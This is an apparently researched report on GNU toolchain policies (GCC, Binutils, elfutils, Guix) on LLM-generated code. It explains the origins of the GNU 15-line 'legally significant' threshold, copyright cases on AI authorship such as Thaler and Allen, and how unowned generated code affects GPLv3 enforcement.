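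Binutils has a broader ban than GCC. It applies to every part of the project, and the statement lists source code, documentation and test suites. Binutils would have to reject a 200-line generated test that GCC could accept. GCC's policy includes the exception for tests that some people asked for in June.

The two projects may also treat small changes differently, though both rely on the GNU Project's idea of legal significance. The Binutils statement gives spelling corrections and small formatting clean-ups as its examples of what is allowed. A generated six-line bug fix is neither, so a Binutils maintainer who followed the examples closely might refuse it. But Binutils exempts generated *code* that is not legally significant, while GCC exempts *contributions*. The Binutils wording therefore makes it easier to argue that five AI-completed lines in a 200-line patch are allowed.

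Binutils is probably more lenient than GCC about rewritten LLM output. Under its policy, using an LLM "to inspire or help create a patch might be OK", and the test is whether LLM output ends up in the patch. A contributor who has rewritten every line could at least argue that the patch passes, which is harder to argue under GCC's ban on derived code. The proposed *Policy on the Use of LLM-generated Content* for elfutils, a set of tools for reading compiled programs, is closer to Binutils on this point. elfutils modelled it on the Binutils and QEMU policies, and its opening rule bars contributions "containing" LLM output without mentioning derivation. Much like GCC's policy, it also allows contributors to use LLMs to research, analyse or debug a contribution.

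For small generated changes, Binutils has a "Generated-By:" line that identifies the LLM, with "GNU-LLM version 1.0" as a made-up example. The line is meant to set a precedent, so that contributors will already be used to labelling generated patches if the project ever accepts larger ones. The label is "still necessary" in the text that Clifton committed but only encouraged in the version on the project's wiki, whereas GCC requires its tag.

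The two projects' policies also differ in scope. Both refer to LLMs rather than AI in general, but Binutils adds that its policy covers any machine-generated contribution whose copyright status is unclear. GCC's policy has no such clause. GCC's working group had noted that "AI" also includes small language models, and a contributor could in theory argue that a model small enough to run on a laptop is not a *large* language model, though a maintainer would be unlikely to accept that argument.

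GCC requires more of the people involved than Binutils does. Binutils requires a human to take part in every submission and refuses any that are fully automated by a bot or script. It does not require that person to understand the patch, and it has no rule about who decides to accept it.

GCC's ban is due for review at the start of 2027, but it will stay in force if the review changes nothing or does not happen. Binutils describes its policy as "not set in stone" but has set no review date. Other projects can copy GCC's policy word for word because GCC has published it under CC0, a legal tool for giving up copyright in a text. That should help O'Donell's plan for matching rules across the GNU Toolchain.

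## Where does the 15-line threshold come from, and what does it measure?

The term "legally significant" comes from the GNU Project's guide for the people who maintain its programs, where it marks the point at which a maintainer must ask a contributor for signed copyright papers. The guide's use of the term has nothing to do with AI, and the GNU Project was using the 15-line figure by 2000, long before LLMs could write patches.

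### How GNU maintainers count

When the FSF owns a program's copyright, the maintainer needs to know whether anyone else has acquired copyright in part of it. Without signed copyright papers for that part, the FSF may lack the right to distribute it and the standing to defend the program's licence in court. But papers take days to arrive, and few people would sign them to correct one line. *Legally Significant Changes*, a page in the GNU Project's guide for maintainers, therefore requires papers only for contributions above "around 15 lines".

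The limit applies to the total of everything a person has ever contributed to the program. A regular series of repeated changes, such as renaming a symbol throughout the code, does not count toward it, however many lines it touches. Bug reports and ideas do not count either, since copyright does not cover ideas. The GNU Project suggests crediting people who contribute these under "Ideas by:", so that nobody has to find them years later to ask whether they also wrote code.

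Before installing a small patch, the maintainer searches the change log for earlier work by the same person and adds it up. If the total is still small, the patch goes in with "(tiny change)" after the author's name. Suppose a newcomer without papers sends three short bug fixes over several years, and also renames a function that appears on 400 lines:

| Change | Lines that count | Running total | What the maintainer does |
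|---|---|---|---|
| 6-line fix | 6 | 6 | Installs it as a "(tiny change)" |
| Rename touching 400 lines | 0 | 6 | Installs it without papers |
| 5-line fix | 5 | 11 | Installs it as a "(tiny change)" |
| 7-line fix | 7 | 18 | Waits for papers covering all the contributor's changes |

The last fix is only one line longer than the first, but it puts the contributor over the limit, and the papers must also cover the 11 lines already in the program.

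Nobody can apply the rule very precisely. The Emacs manual sets the limit at "roughly, fewer than 15 lines" and illustrates it with three five-line patches, which add up to exactly 15. The GNU Project does not explain whether a deleted line counts, or whether a slightly altered line counts as much as a new one. A programmer can also write the same function call on one line or five. Test code gets no special treatment, so Gupta's patch from the first section, with eight lines of compiler code and eleven of test code, would exceed the limit by itself.

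### From ten lines to fifteen

The threshold used to be about ten lines, according to *GNU Maintenance Instructions*, an older GNU Project guide that came with a 1999 release of Autoconf, a tool that prepares programs for building on different systems. The guide asked maintainers to keep track of everyone who made significant changes, so that the FSF could register the copyright in later versions. A change of "ten lines or so" to a large program was not significant, and neither were "a few such changes". Three ten-line patches might therefore have been considered insignificant, although they total twice today's limit.

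The GNU Project's *Information for maintainers of GNU software* (2000) used the figure of 15 lines for a different purpose. Maintainers had to record who wrote what in a file called AUTHORS, but could leave out anyone who had contributed fewer than 15 lines of minor changes. The guide already warned that small changes can add up. It also required maintainers to get papers for "significant changes", but gave no line count for these. A separate rule still used the figure of ten, requiring a copyright notice in any file longer than ten lines.

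At some point after 2000, the GNU Project tied the 15-line figure directly to copyright papers. Its example of the "(tiny change)" mark is dated November 2002, so the mark is probably about that old. The GNU Project's *Information for maintainers of GNU software* dates from June 2024, more than a year before GNU Binutils applied the term "legally significant" to LLMs in the policy that became the model for GCC's.

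Neither the 2000 guide nor the current page on significant changes cites a statute or court case for the number. GNU projects also do not all use the same number. In *Standing up for human crafting*, a May 2026 proposal on generative AI, Ludovic Courtès reported that Gnulib refuses "legally significant" pieces of generated code and takes this to mean more than 10 lines.

### Nine lines in court

Copyright law has no minimum number of lines. A contributor owns a copyright in a patch only if the patch is original enough. Copying infringes somebody else's copyright only if it takes enough of the protected work, judged by importance as well as length. The GNU limit is a rough test of whether the contributor owns a copyright, but people easily mistake it for a limit on how much anyone may copy.

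*Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2014), a decision by the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, shows the difference. Oracle owns Java, a programming language with a large library of ready-made code. Google itself wrote most of the code for the corresponding parts of Android, its phone software, but Android also contained a nine-line Java function called rangeCheck. The engineer who had written rangeCheck for Sun, Java's previous owner, later worked for Google and contributed two files that included it.

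Google admitted copying the nine-line rangeCheck function. Its only defence was that nine lines were trivial compared with the 2.8 million in the Java packages. A jury found that Google had infringed the copyright, and the appeal court upheld the finding. The court wrote that if Google meant a copier must take some minimum number of lines to infringe, the argument was "without merit". The judges also relied on the function's importance. Oracle's expert had testified that an Android device calls rangeCheck 2,600 times while starting up.

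The same decision covered eight complete files that Google had used only for testing and never put on a phone. The jury had excused that copying as trivial, but the trial judge overruled the jury and the appeal court agreed. Nobody had contradicted the expert's testimony that even use in testing was significant. GCC's exception for test cases therefore offers no legal protection if an LLM fills a test with somebody else's code.

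In the rangeCheck ruling, the court decided only that a jury could reasonably find infringement on the evidence it had heard. It did not decide that copying any nine lines infringes, or consider whether a person who had written only those nine lines would own a copyright in them. The GNU Project may well be right that someone who writes nine new lines for a compiler has no copyright to assign, but a 15-line limit gives no protection when the lines come from another program. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that Google did not need Oracle's permission to copy the Java interface because the copying was fair use, but that ruling did not cover rangeCheck.

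The 15-line threshold is the GNU Project's estimate of when a patch is worth the paperwork, so lechynte overstates its authority by calling it "the threshold at which copyright matters".

### Does the limit apply to the person, the tool or the patch?

The GNU rule keeps a running total for each person, which is easy to follow when that person wrote the code. GCC applies the term "legally significant" to "contributions" generated by an LLM and does not mention a total, so it is unclear what a maintainer should add up.

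The 15-line threshold cannot apply to the total of everything a submitter has ever written. Jonathan Wakely, a GCC maintainer, passed 15 lines long ago. If the threshold worked this way, any patch of his would add to a legally significant total, so he could not submit even a one-line generated fix, while a newcomer could. GCC is very unlikely to have meant to trust newcomers more than its own maintainers.

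A maintainer could instead count only the generated lines that each person submits. This stays close to the GNU text and stops people from splitting a large generated change into small ones. But it gives every developer a lifetime allowance of about 15 generated lines, which the most active contributors would soon use up. If an LLM had written the three fixes in the table, their submitter would have reached the limit with the third. Christopher Albert, who had developed many GCC patches with AI tools by April, could have reached it in an afternoon.

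Adding up each LLM's output across all contributors would be stricter still, because the whole project would reach the limit after two or three patches. The GNU guide does not support this, since an LLM is not a person. Nobody could keep the count either, because GCC does not require the "Assisted-by:" tag to name the model.

The easiest method is to judge each patch by itself, because a maintainer can count its lines without searching the project's history. But a contributor could then submit a 60-line generated optimisation as ten six-line patches, unless reviewers treated connected patches as one contribution.

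Counting each person's generated lines fits the GNU rule best. In practice, reviewers will probably look at the current patch and anything obviously connected with it. They could search for a contributor's "Assisted-by:" tags, as GNU maintainers search for "(tiny change)". But generated tests carry the same tag, and GCC has not decided whether lines in those tests count towards the total.

A human author who passes 15 lines can sign papers that cover all their earlier work, and the maintainer can then install the new patch, but GCC has no such remedy for LLM output. If an LLM had generated the three fixes in the table, a maintainer who kept a running total would decline the seven-line fix, but the other 11 lines would already be in the compiler. GCC's policy has no procedure for dealing with those lines.

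### Can generated code be legally significant?

The GNU limit measures how much copyrighted work a person has contributed. US law and many other legal systems require a human author for copyright, so purely generated code may not be copyrightable. In that case, strictly speaking, no amount of it is significant for copyright.

Interpreted that way, GCC's policy would do nearly the opposite of what its drafters wanted. Maintainers could accept a 500-line optimisation written entirely by an LLM, because it would be legally insignificant. But read literally, the policy would still require them to decline the 200-line handwritten patch with five auto-completed lines.

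The rule must therefore mean code that would be legally significant if a person had written it. GCC's wording supports this. The exception for tests covers "legally significant" contributions even when an LLM generated all of the code, and such a test can be significant only in this hypothetical sense. GNU Binutils uses the term the same way. It permits generated code that is "not legally significant", a condition that would exclude nothing if all generated code met it.

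This reading gives a workable rule, but whether it makes sense depends on what GCC wants to avoid. It does if the worry is code that nobody owns. A six-line fix probably has no copyright even when a person writes it, and GCC has long accepted such fixes without papers, so it loses nothing by accepting the same six lines from an LLM. A person who writes a 60-line optimisation probably does own a copyright in it, while an LLM's version may leave GCC with 60 lines that nobody owns. The threshold separates patches that would be copyrighted if a person wrote them from patches that would not. A generated rename across 400 lines should therefore be acceptable, because it would have no copyright even if a person had written it.

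lechynte gives a different reason for reusing the term, that in both settings the question is whether a contribution has "a copyrightable human author behind it". But GNU maintainers never had to ask that. They took the human author for granted and asked only whether that person had written enough to need papers.

The threshold fits much less well with Wakely's other concern, that an LLM might reproduce someone else's code, because it counts lines by submitter and not by the program they were copied from. Length does matter to this concern, since a longer passage is more likely to contain something that copyright protects, and copied code has a human author, so there is no need for a hypothetical one. But if the fixes of 6, 5 and 7 lines each copy from a different program, the submitter's total of 18 is over the limit even though no owner has had more than seven lines copied. If three contributors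 each submit eight different lines from the same program, 24 of its lines have been copied, but each contributor is under the limit. The nine lines of rangeCheck would also pass.

A project concerned mainly with copying would have more reason to compare generated code with existing programs than to add up lines by submitter, and no obvious reason to exempt tests. These rules are therefore evidence that the drafters were thinking about code that no one owns. The evidence is weak, because they may have just picked a term that GNU maintainers already knew and that Binutils had applied to LLMs nine months earlier.

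### Creative and mechanical changes in GNU Guix

Developers of GNU Guix, a system for installing and managing software, debated a different way to set the threshold. Much of their work is writing package definitions, which record where to download a program, which version to use and what other software it needs. A definition can easily be longer than 15 lines even though nearly every line is a plain fact.

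In the proposal he submitted on 17 May, Courtès pledged that Guix would neither use nor encourage generative AI. Contributors were to respect that choice, but Guix could still accept generated code of up to 15 lines "to ensure the contributor has a valid copyright claim on the code". This reason reverses the GNU rule, under which a person who contributes fewer than 15 lines has no copyright that needs paperwork, so a low limit can make a copyright claim unnecessary but cannot give the contributor a valid one.

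Line counts also suit Guix badly, because a clever ten-line algorithm would pass but a 30-line list of facts about a package would not. Guix's existing *guix import* command writes package definitions from information in other software collections. Under a strict line count, a contributor could submit a long definition from that command but not a nearly identical one from an LLM. One participant opposed using line counts to reject generated code, and wanted Guix to reject poor or legally doubtful code and judge the rest on its merits.

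Tournier (2026) reworded the proposal in response to many such comments. The new text used the GNU term "legally significant" and gave two kinds of generated work that would not qualify. One was code shorter than 15 lines, a limit kept from the earlier text. The other was package definitions of any length that are "evidently not creative", like those *guix import* produces. Tournier also wanted to confine AI-assisted contributions to the part of Guix that holds the package definitions.

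lechynte describes a purer version of the idea, taken from a commenter called GNUtoo. Guix would refuse creative output from an LLM and accept output that is not creative, such as mechanical conversions, package metadata, and the kind of edits that Guix's own updating and formatting commands make. Length would not matter.

This is closer to copyright law, which protects originality rather than bulk, and it extends the GNU Project's existing exemption for repeated changes. It is also harder to apply. Two competent maintainers would count the same eight lines of compiler code in Gupta's patch but could disagree about whether those lines are creative, because the formula itself is an idea that anyone may use, and there may be only a few sensible ways to express it in GCC's notation. The test also doesn't resolve the puzzle about authorship. If an LLM cannot be an author, its output is "creative"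 only in the sense that it would be if a person had written it.

Replacing the line count with a test of creativity would probably matter less for GCC than for Guix. A compiler is mostly algorithms, and maintainers can already treat a large mechanical edit as insignificant under the GNU rule. The new test could even be stricter, since it might exclude a short but ingenious fix that the present policy allows.

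Guix lists the proposal as withdrawn, under the later title "Commitments and policy on the use of 'generative artificial intelligence'". lechynte reports that the distinction between creative and non-creative output "didn't pass", but nobody voted on it separately. Courtès's and Tournier's texts also committed Guix to refusing to package software written mostly by AI, which gave people other reasons to object. Under the draft rules in *Guix Common Document Process* (Tournier, Lopez and Courtès, 2024), a proposal is withdrawn if fewer than a quarter of team members reply or if one disapproves. The outcome is therefore poor evidence that Guix developers preferred to count lines.

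## Can anyone own the copyright in AI-generated code?

In the United States, almost certainly nobody owns the copyright in code that an LLM generates from a simple request. A programmer who rewrites the code or adds to it can own the copyright in their contribution. Courts have not settled how much a person must contribute, and the two leading cases are about pictures. Some other countries may grant copyright more readily. Wakely's statement in April that AI-generated code "is not copyrightable" is therefore too broad, though it is probably right about the patches of most concern to GCC.

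### The US Copyright Office on prompts

In the United States, copyright exists as soon as an author writes an original work down. But American authors generally have to register a work with the U.S. Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement. The Office's view of AI therefore matters in practice, although a court may reject it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest statement of that view. It treats an author as the person who turns an idea, which copyright does not cover, into expression, such as the particular lines of a program. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not make the user an author "given current generally available technology", because the user supplies the idea and the AI system works out the expression.

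To illustrate this, the Office prompted an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe in the fog. The system left out the detailed woodwork that the prompt requested. It filled in the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt did not mention, and showed a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

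The report's closest precedent for GCC is *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a 1989 appeals court decision about a company that had commissioned a program. The judges held that whoever supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than "the supplier of the disk on which the program is stored". Asking an LLM to make GCC recognise a certain pattern looks much like commissioning a programmer to do it, except that an LLM, unlike a human programmer, cannot own the copyright in the result.

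The U.S. Copyright Office also did not think that revising a prompt many times makes the user the author of the output. Copyright requires original expression, however hard someone worked, and the Office compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again. Choosing the best result is not authorship either. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had argued that users should count as authors when their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception. The Office accepted that better tools might one day give users that much control, but noted that more automation could instead reduce it. With a coding agent, a programmer can dictate a function almost line by line or let the agent choose the files, the structure and the names.

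### What a person can still own

The U.S. Copyright Office was much more favourable to people who do part of the work themselves. Using AI to brainstorm or to find errors in code does not affect the copyright in what the person then writes. People who feed their own work into an AI system also keep the copyright in whatever remains recognisable in the output. For example, an artist gave an image generator a hand-drawn picture of a mask with roses, and the Office registered the resulting image, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible. By the same reasoning, a programmer who has an LLM convert their own function from C to C++ should keep the copyright in whatever remains recognisable after the conversion.

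A person can also own the copyright in creative changes they make to generated material, or in a creative arrangement of it. In an early case, the
Copyright Office registered the text a comic book's author had written and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images, which an AI system had generated. A film with AI-generated special effects can still be copyrighted, even if the effects alone cannot. GCC would likewise keep the copyright in its human-written code if it accepted some generated functions.

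These principles work less well for program code than for pictures, because much of a program is method, which copyright does not protect. If there is only one sensible way to write a particular check in GCC, even a human author may have no copyright in those lines.

### What *Thaler* decided

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The application listed an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the only author and Thaler as the owner. It described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter.

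Thaler lost in the trial court and again on appeal. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act does not define "author", but many of its rules make sense only for people. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow or children, and owners must sign a document to transfer a copyright. The court added that the Copyright Office had already required a human author before Congress passed the Act in 1976.

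Thaler also argued that the machine was in effect an employee, since US law treats employers as the authors when their staff create a work. The judges replied that this rule also requires a human to have created the work. The trial judge had reasoned that the machine never had a copyright to pass on to Thaler. GCC's older legal route, assigning copyright to the FSF, has the same problem, because the contributor of a purely generated patch may have no copyright to assign.

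The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a person who uses an AI to make a work can be its author, which is the question that matters most to programmers. Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges refused to consider this argument because he had not made it to the Copyright Office. They also did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, or how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work. The court called disputes about the amount of human contribution "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed the machine as the only author.

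In one passage, the judges wrote that the human author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a legal commentary, therefore expects the ruling to have little practical effect, since an applicant can name the user as the author. But the Copyright Office has refused material from applicants who did name a person, including the comic book images. The judges mentioned the comic book refusal without deciding whether it was right.

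*Thaler* rules out only the LLM as the author of a patch. A GCC contributor would normally submit the patch under their own name, so the ruling does not settle whether the contributor is its author.

Thaler then asked the Supreme Court the broader question of whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reported that the Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) notes that people on both sides of the debate had wanted the Court to clarify the law, while the government's lawyer had advised it not to take the case. The refusal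 leaves the appeal ruling in place but does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it.

The Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Thaler* does not show that a whole project can lose its copyright by including AI-generated code. The case was about a picture with no claimed human contribution, and the Copyright Office's film example suggests the opposite. At the end of July, developers of GHC, a Haskell compiler, were debating their own LLM policy on the ghc-devs mailing list (2026). One participant cited news of the refusal to support a warning that a project with a significant amount of AI-generated code could lose legal recognition of its copyright.

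### *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the case to watch

Jason Allen did name himself as the author of his picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He made it with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*, then edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture, and Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

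According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compared his use of AI to using a camera. This is a serious argument because the Supreme Court held in 1884 that photographs can be copyrighted. The Court reasoned that although a machine makes the image, the photographer poses the subject and chooses the costume and setting. The Copyright Office answers that Allen, unlike a photographer, did not control what ended up in the picture.

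Allen and the U.S. Copyright Office disagree only about the image that Midjourney generated, before Allen edited it. The Office accepts that his later edits added creative work. Its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, says that Allen could probably have registered the picture if he had excluded the part that Midjourney generated. The Office has also registered thousands of works made with AI, up from the hundreds it reported a year earlier.

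Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported on 7 July 2026 that Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal. Even a decision may not settle the matter, because the Office argues that the judge should defer to its expertise and overturn the refusal only if it was unreasonable on the evidence the Office had. The Office also argues, more narrowly, that it could not register Allen's own edits because he refused to limit his claim to them. If Allen wins on the main point, programmers who steer an LLM through hundreds of prompts will have a much better claim to the result.

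### The EU, the UK and China

Copyright law differs from country to country, and people use GCC all over the world. An AI-generated patch could therefore have a copyright owner in one country and none in another.

The EU protects a work, including a computer program, if it is the "author's own intellectual creation", meaning that a person made free and creative choices in it. The U.S. Copyright Office cited a 2024 survey in which EU member states agreed that only a natural person can be an author, and that AI-generated content may qualify for copyright only if the human input in the creative process was significant. A Czech court held the same year that an AI tool cannot be an author. The European test therefore resembles the American one, and in both places it is unsettled whether detailed prompts count as creative choices.

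The UK took a different approach long before LLMs existed. Section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever makes the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as the author, and protection lasts 50 years from when the work was made. On its face, this could give a programmer a copyright even in code that an LLM generated from one prompt.

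That reading has two problems. The programmer who wrote the prompt might have made the "arrangements", but so might the company that built and runs the LLM. The Act also protects written works only if they are original, and it is hard to say what makes a work original if no person created it. When the UK government reviewed section 9(3) in 2021 and 2022, it found no case that applied the rule to AI. It kept the rule but left open the possibility of changing it, and in December 2024 it opened a consultation that again asked the public about computer-generated works.

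India has a similar clause, under which the author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes its creation. Its copyright office refused an application that named DABUS, another of Thaler's AI systems, as the author. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reports that the office did so after Thaler refused to amend the authorship details. As in the United States, the refusal did not settle whether the user of an AI system could be an author.

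In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judges pointed to his more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments. Allen wrote about four times as many prompts, and the US Copyright Office gave him no credit for them. The Chinese decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a court can require human authorship, as the US does, and still reach the opposite result.

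### Four ways to write a patch

The table applies these rules to a 60-line optimisation for GCC, assuming the code would be original enough for copyright if a person wrote it.

| How the contributor works | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no edits | Almost certainly no copyright | Almost certainly no copyright | Possible under section 9(3), but untested |
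| Many prompts, no edits | Probably no copyright; *Allen* could change this | Unclear; depends on whether the prompts contain creative choices | Possible, but untested |
| Heavy rewriting of a generated draft | Probably yes, for the rewritten parts | Probably yes, for the rewritten parts | Probably yes for the rewritten parts; untested for the rest |
| Human design and main code, with generated parts | Yes, for the human-written code | Yes, for the human-written code | Yes for the human-written code; untested for the rest |

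It is about as certain as it can be without a ruling on code that US copyright doesn't protect code generated from a single prompt. The contributor could still argue that the user of the machine is the author, an argument Thaler raised too late. But the argument would be weak here because a one-line request contains little except an idea.

The answer is less certain when a contributor uses many prompts, because nobody knows how exact the instructions must be for the contributor to count as the code's author. Suppose the contributor reads each version, points out a missing case, asks for a different data structure, and continues for fifty rounds. Most of these prompts describe what the code should do, which is an idea, so the Copyright Office would probably refuse to register the result. But a contributor can give instructions so exact that they leave the LLM almost nothing to decide. If the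 prompt already contains the code and the LLM only copies it into the right file, the contributor wrote that code.

Heavy rewriting gives the contributor a much better claim. If the contributor rewrites 45 of the 60 lines, with a new structure and different handling of special cases, copyright can protect those lines. US law requires very little creativity, but renaming variables and tidying the layout would probably not be enough. The principle is fairly certain, but how it applies to a particular patch is not, especially if the contributor kept no earlier drafts to show who wrote what.

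The contributor's position is strongest in the fourth case, if "design" includes writing code. A developer who writes the 40 lines at the centre of the optimisation and has an LLM fill in two small helper functions owns those 40 lines as any other programmer would. Arranging the functions creatively might give the whole some protection, though the Copyright Office generally considers two or three elements too few. If the developer writes only a design document and the LLM writes all the code, the developer owns the document but is otherwise in the same position as someone who wrote a long prompt.

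GCC's policy would probably bar all four patches, although a contributor could own most of the code in the last two.

### Albert against Wakely

Christopher Albert, who had written many GCC patches with AI tools, made a similar argument on the GCC mailing list (2026) in April, replying to Wakely's description of the draft policy. He cited the Copyright Office's report for the United States, the "own intellectual creation" standard for the EU, and section 9(3) for the UK. He wrote that these laws "do not, in my view, support a simple categorical rule" against code written with substantial help from AI. He argued that they require asking whether a human had enough authorship of the final result and enough control over it.

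Albert described the three legal systems accurately but left out the American report's least helpful finding for Albert's case, that prompts alone are not enough to establish authorship. This matters for Albert's own patches because reviewing and testing a tool's code take skill but do not add expression, and the Copyright Office does not treat approving an AI system's output as writing it. Any rewriting that Albert did would count toward authorship.

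Albert's preferred test, whether the contributor takes full responsibility for the patch, does not come from copyright law. Responsibility is separate from ownership, so a person can take responsibility for code that nobody owns. The test may be a good rule for a software project, but the laws Albert cited do not support it any more than they support a ban.

Wakely used both "unclear" and "not copyrightable" to describe generated code on the GCC mailing list, and "unclear" is more accurate. Oracle takes a similar position for OpenJDK, the Java project that Pinski had held up as an example. In a passage quoted on the ghc-devs mailing list, Oracle describes users' rights in AI output as "the subject of active litigation".

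Wakely also gave the lack of copyright as the reason an LLM cannot sign the Developer Certificate of Origin. The better reason is that an LLM is not a person and cannot make a legal promise.

In his reply to Albert, Wakely did not discuss the EU or the UK.

The sources support Wakely on the ownership of lines that an LLM chose itself, at least in the United States and probably in the EU. They support Albert on whole patches, which may also contain a person's own work, and on the need to judge each case separately. Authorship law alone therefore does not justify refusing every large patch that contains generated code.

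A project could still prefer a simple ban because the legal test is slow to apply. The Copyright Office needed what its lawyers call "substantial correspondence" with Allen to work out who had made which parts of one picture. GCC's reviewers would have to ask similar questions about every large patch written with an LLM, though Wakely did not give this as a reason for the ban. Whether they would need to ask depends on how badly code without an owner would harm GCC's licence.

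## What would code without copyright do to the GPLv3?

Anyone could copy generated code that nobody owns from GCC into a closed-source program, but the GPLv3 would still protect the rest of GCC. Copying would do little harm if only a few functions were unprotected, but much more if a large component useful outside GCC were.

### How a copyright holder enforces the GPLv3

Suppose a company adds support for its own processor to GCC, sells the resulting compiler and refuses to give its customers the source code. Someone who owns the copyright in part of GCC could sue, and would have to do four things:

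1. Show that they own the copyright in some of the code.
2. Show that the company copied protected parts of that code.
3. Answer the company's likely defence, that the GPLv3 gave it permission.
4. Show that the company broke the licence's conditions, so that it no longer had permission.

A court can then order the company to stop selling the compiler and pay damages. That threat gives companies a reason to release the source code instead.

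Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), people can receive and run GCC without accepting the licence. But they need its permission to modify or distribute GCC, so anyone who does either indicates acceptance (section 9). A company can distribute a modified version only if it licenses "the entire work, as a whole" under the GPLv3 (section 5), and it must supply the source code along with the compiled program (section 6).

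Section 8 automatically ends the company's rights if it breaks these conditions, but the company can recover them. If it stops the violation, its permission returns provisionally, and becomes permanent unless the copyright holder complains within 60 days. If this is the first complaint the company has received from that copyright holder, it can also keep its permission by fixing the problem within 30 days.

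All of this depends on copyright, as the definitions in section 0 show. "The Program" means a "copyrightable work". To "modify" it means to copy or adapt it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". To "propagate" it, which includes distributing it, means to do something that would infringe copyright if done without permission. A person who copies only lines that nobody owns needs no permission, so the licence's conditions don't apply.

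### Who can sue over GCC?

The FSF can enforce the license on code that contributors have assigned to it. For other code, the GNU Project leaves legal action to the authors. GCC contains both kinds, so a company that copies the whole compiler could be sued by the FSF, an individual contributor, or a contributor's employer. If it copies a single file, only the owners of code in that file can sue.

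Section 8 also applies separately to each copyright holder. A company could settle with the FSF and still lack permission from a DCO contributor. If nobody owns a generated function, no one can sue over the copying of that function alone, so the company has no one to settle with.

Contract law might offer another way to enforce the licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018, found software in it under version 2 of the GPL, and sued in 2021 to get the source code, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It sued as a customer rather than as a copyright owner. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reports that in December 2023 a California court held that federal copyright law did not displace this contract claim, and refused to decide the case in Vizio's favour without a trial. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave 10 August 2026 as the scheduled start of the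 jury trial.

If customers can enforce the GPL as a contract, a customer who buys a modified GCC could demand the source of everything in it, including generated functions. But the contract would not bind a company that copies only an unowned generated function. Section 9 treats people as accepting the licence when they modify or propagate a covered work, and the licence defines both terms by reference to copyright, so copying only unowned code does not count as acceptance.

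### A 40-line function in a 1,000-line file

Imagine a 1,000-line GCC file in which an LLM generated one 40-line function from a simple prompt. The function does not copy anyone's code. People wrote the other 960 lines, which are original enough for copyright. The table shows what a company could do with this file under US law, and what would change if the LLM had generated 600 of the lines.

| What the company does | 40 lines generated | 600 lines generated |
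|---|---|---|
| Copies only the generated code into its own closed compiler | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copies the whole file into its own closed compiler | Infringes the copyright in the other 960 lines | Infringes the copyright in the other 400 lines |
| Sells a modified GCC that includes the file | Must release all the source, including the 40 lines | Must release all the source, including the 600 lines |
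| Copies the generated code and replaces the rest | Must write a substitute for 960 lines | Must write a substitute for 400 lines |

In the third row, the company has to release code that nobody owns because it may use the handwritten code only if it releases the whole source. For the same reason, it must release the changes that it wrote and owns. Most companies that distribute GCC distribute all of it, so neither 40 nor 600 generated lines would make any difference to them.

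A company that took only the 40-line function would probably gain little. A typical GCC function calls other GCC functions and works on GCC's own data structures, so it does nothing useful by itself. The company would have to adapt it to a different compiler, and might find it easier to write a new function or ask an LLM for one.

If an LLM generated 600 of 1,000 lines, the result depends on what those 600 lines do. They might contain a complete optimisation, with the 400 handwritten lines only connecting it to the rest of GCC. A company with its own compiler would have to write new connecting code anyway, so it could take the optimisation without following the GPLv3, and the copyright in the other 400 lines would hardly matter. If people wrote the optimisation and the LLM generated 600 lines of routine checks, the company would gain much less.

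The company would also have to find out which lines are free to copy. GCC's "Assisted-by:" tag would help, because the public history shows which commit added each line. Developers may later rewrite much of a generated function and own the copyright in their changes, but the original version stays in the history, where the company can copy it. A commit that mixes handwritten and generated lines is riskier to copy from, because the tag applies to the whole commit.

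The answer may also differ by country. Ukraine has a special right similar to copyright that can cover a computer program's output and may belong to the program's lawful user, according to *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which is separate from the FSF. The GPLv3 defines "copyright" to include "copyright-like laws" for other kinds of works, so a Ukrainian contributor could argue that the licence covers the generated function there.

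### Registering a program that contains generated code

American copyright owners generally need to register their work before they can sue, and generated code complicates registration. The Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim if it is more than trivial. The guidance does not define that threshold in lines of code.

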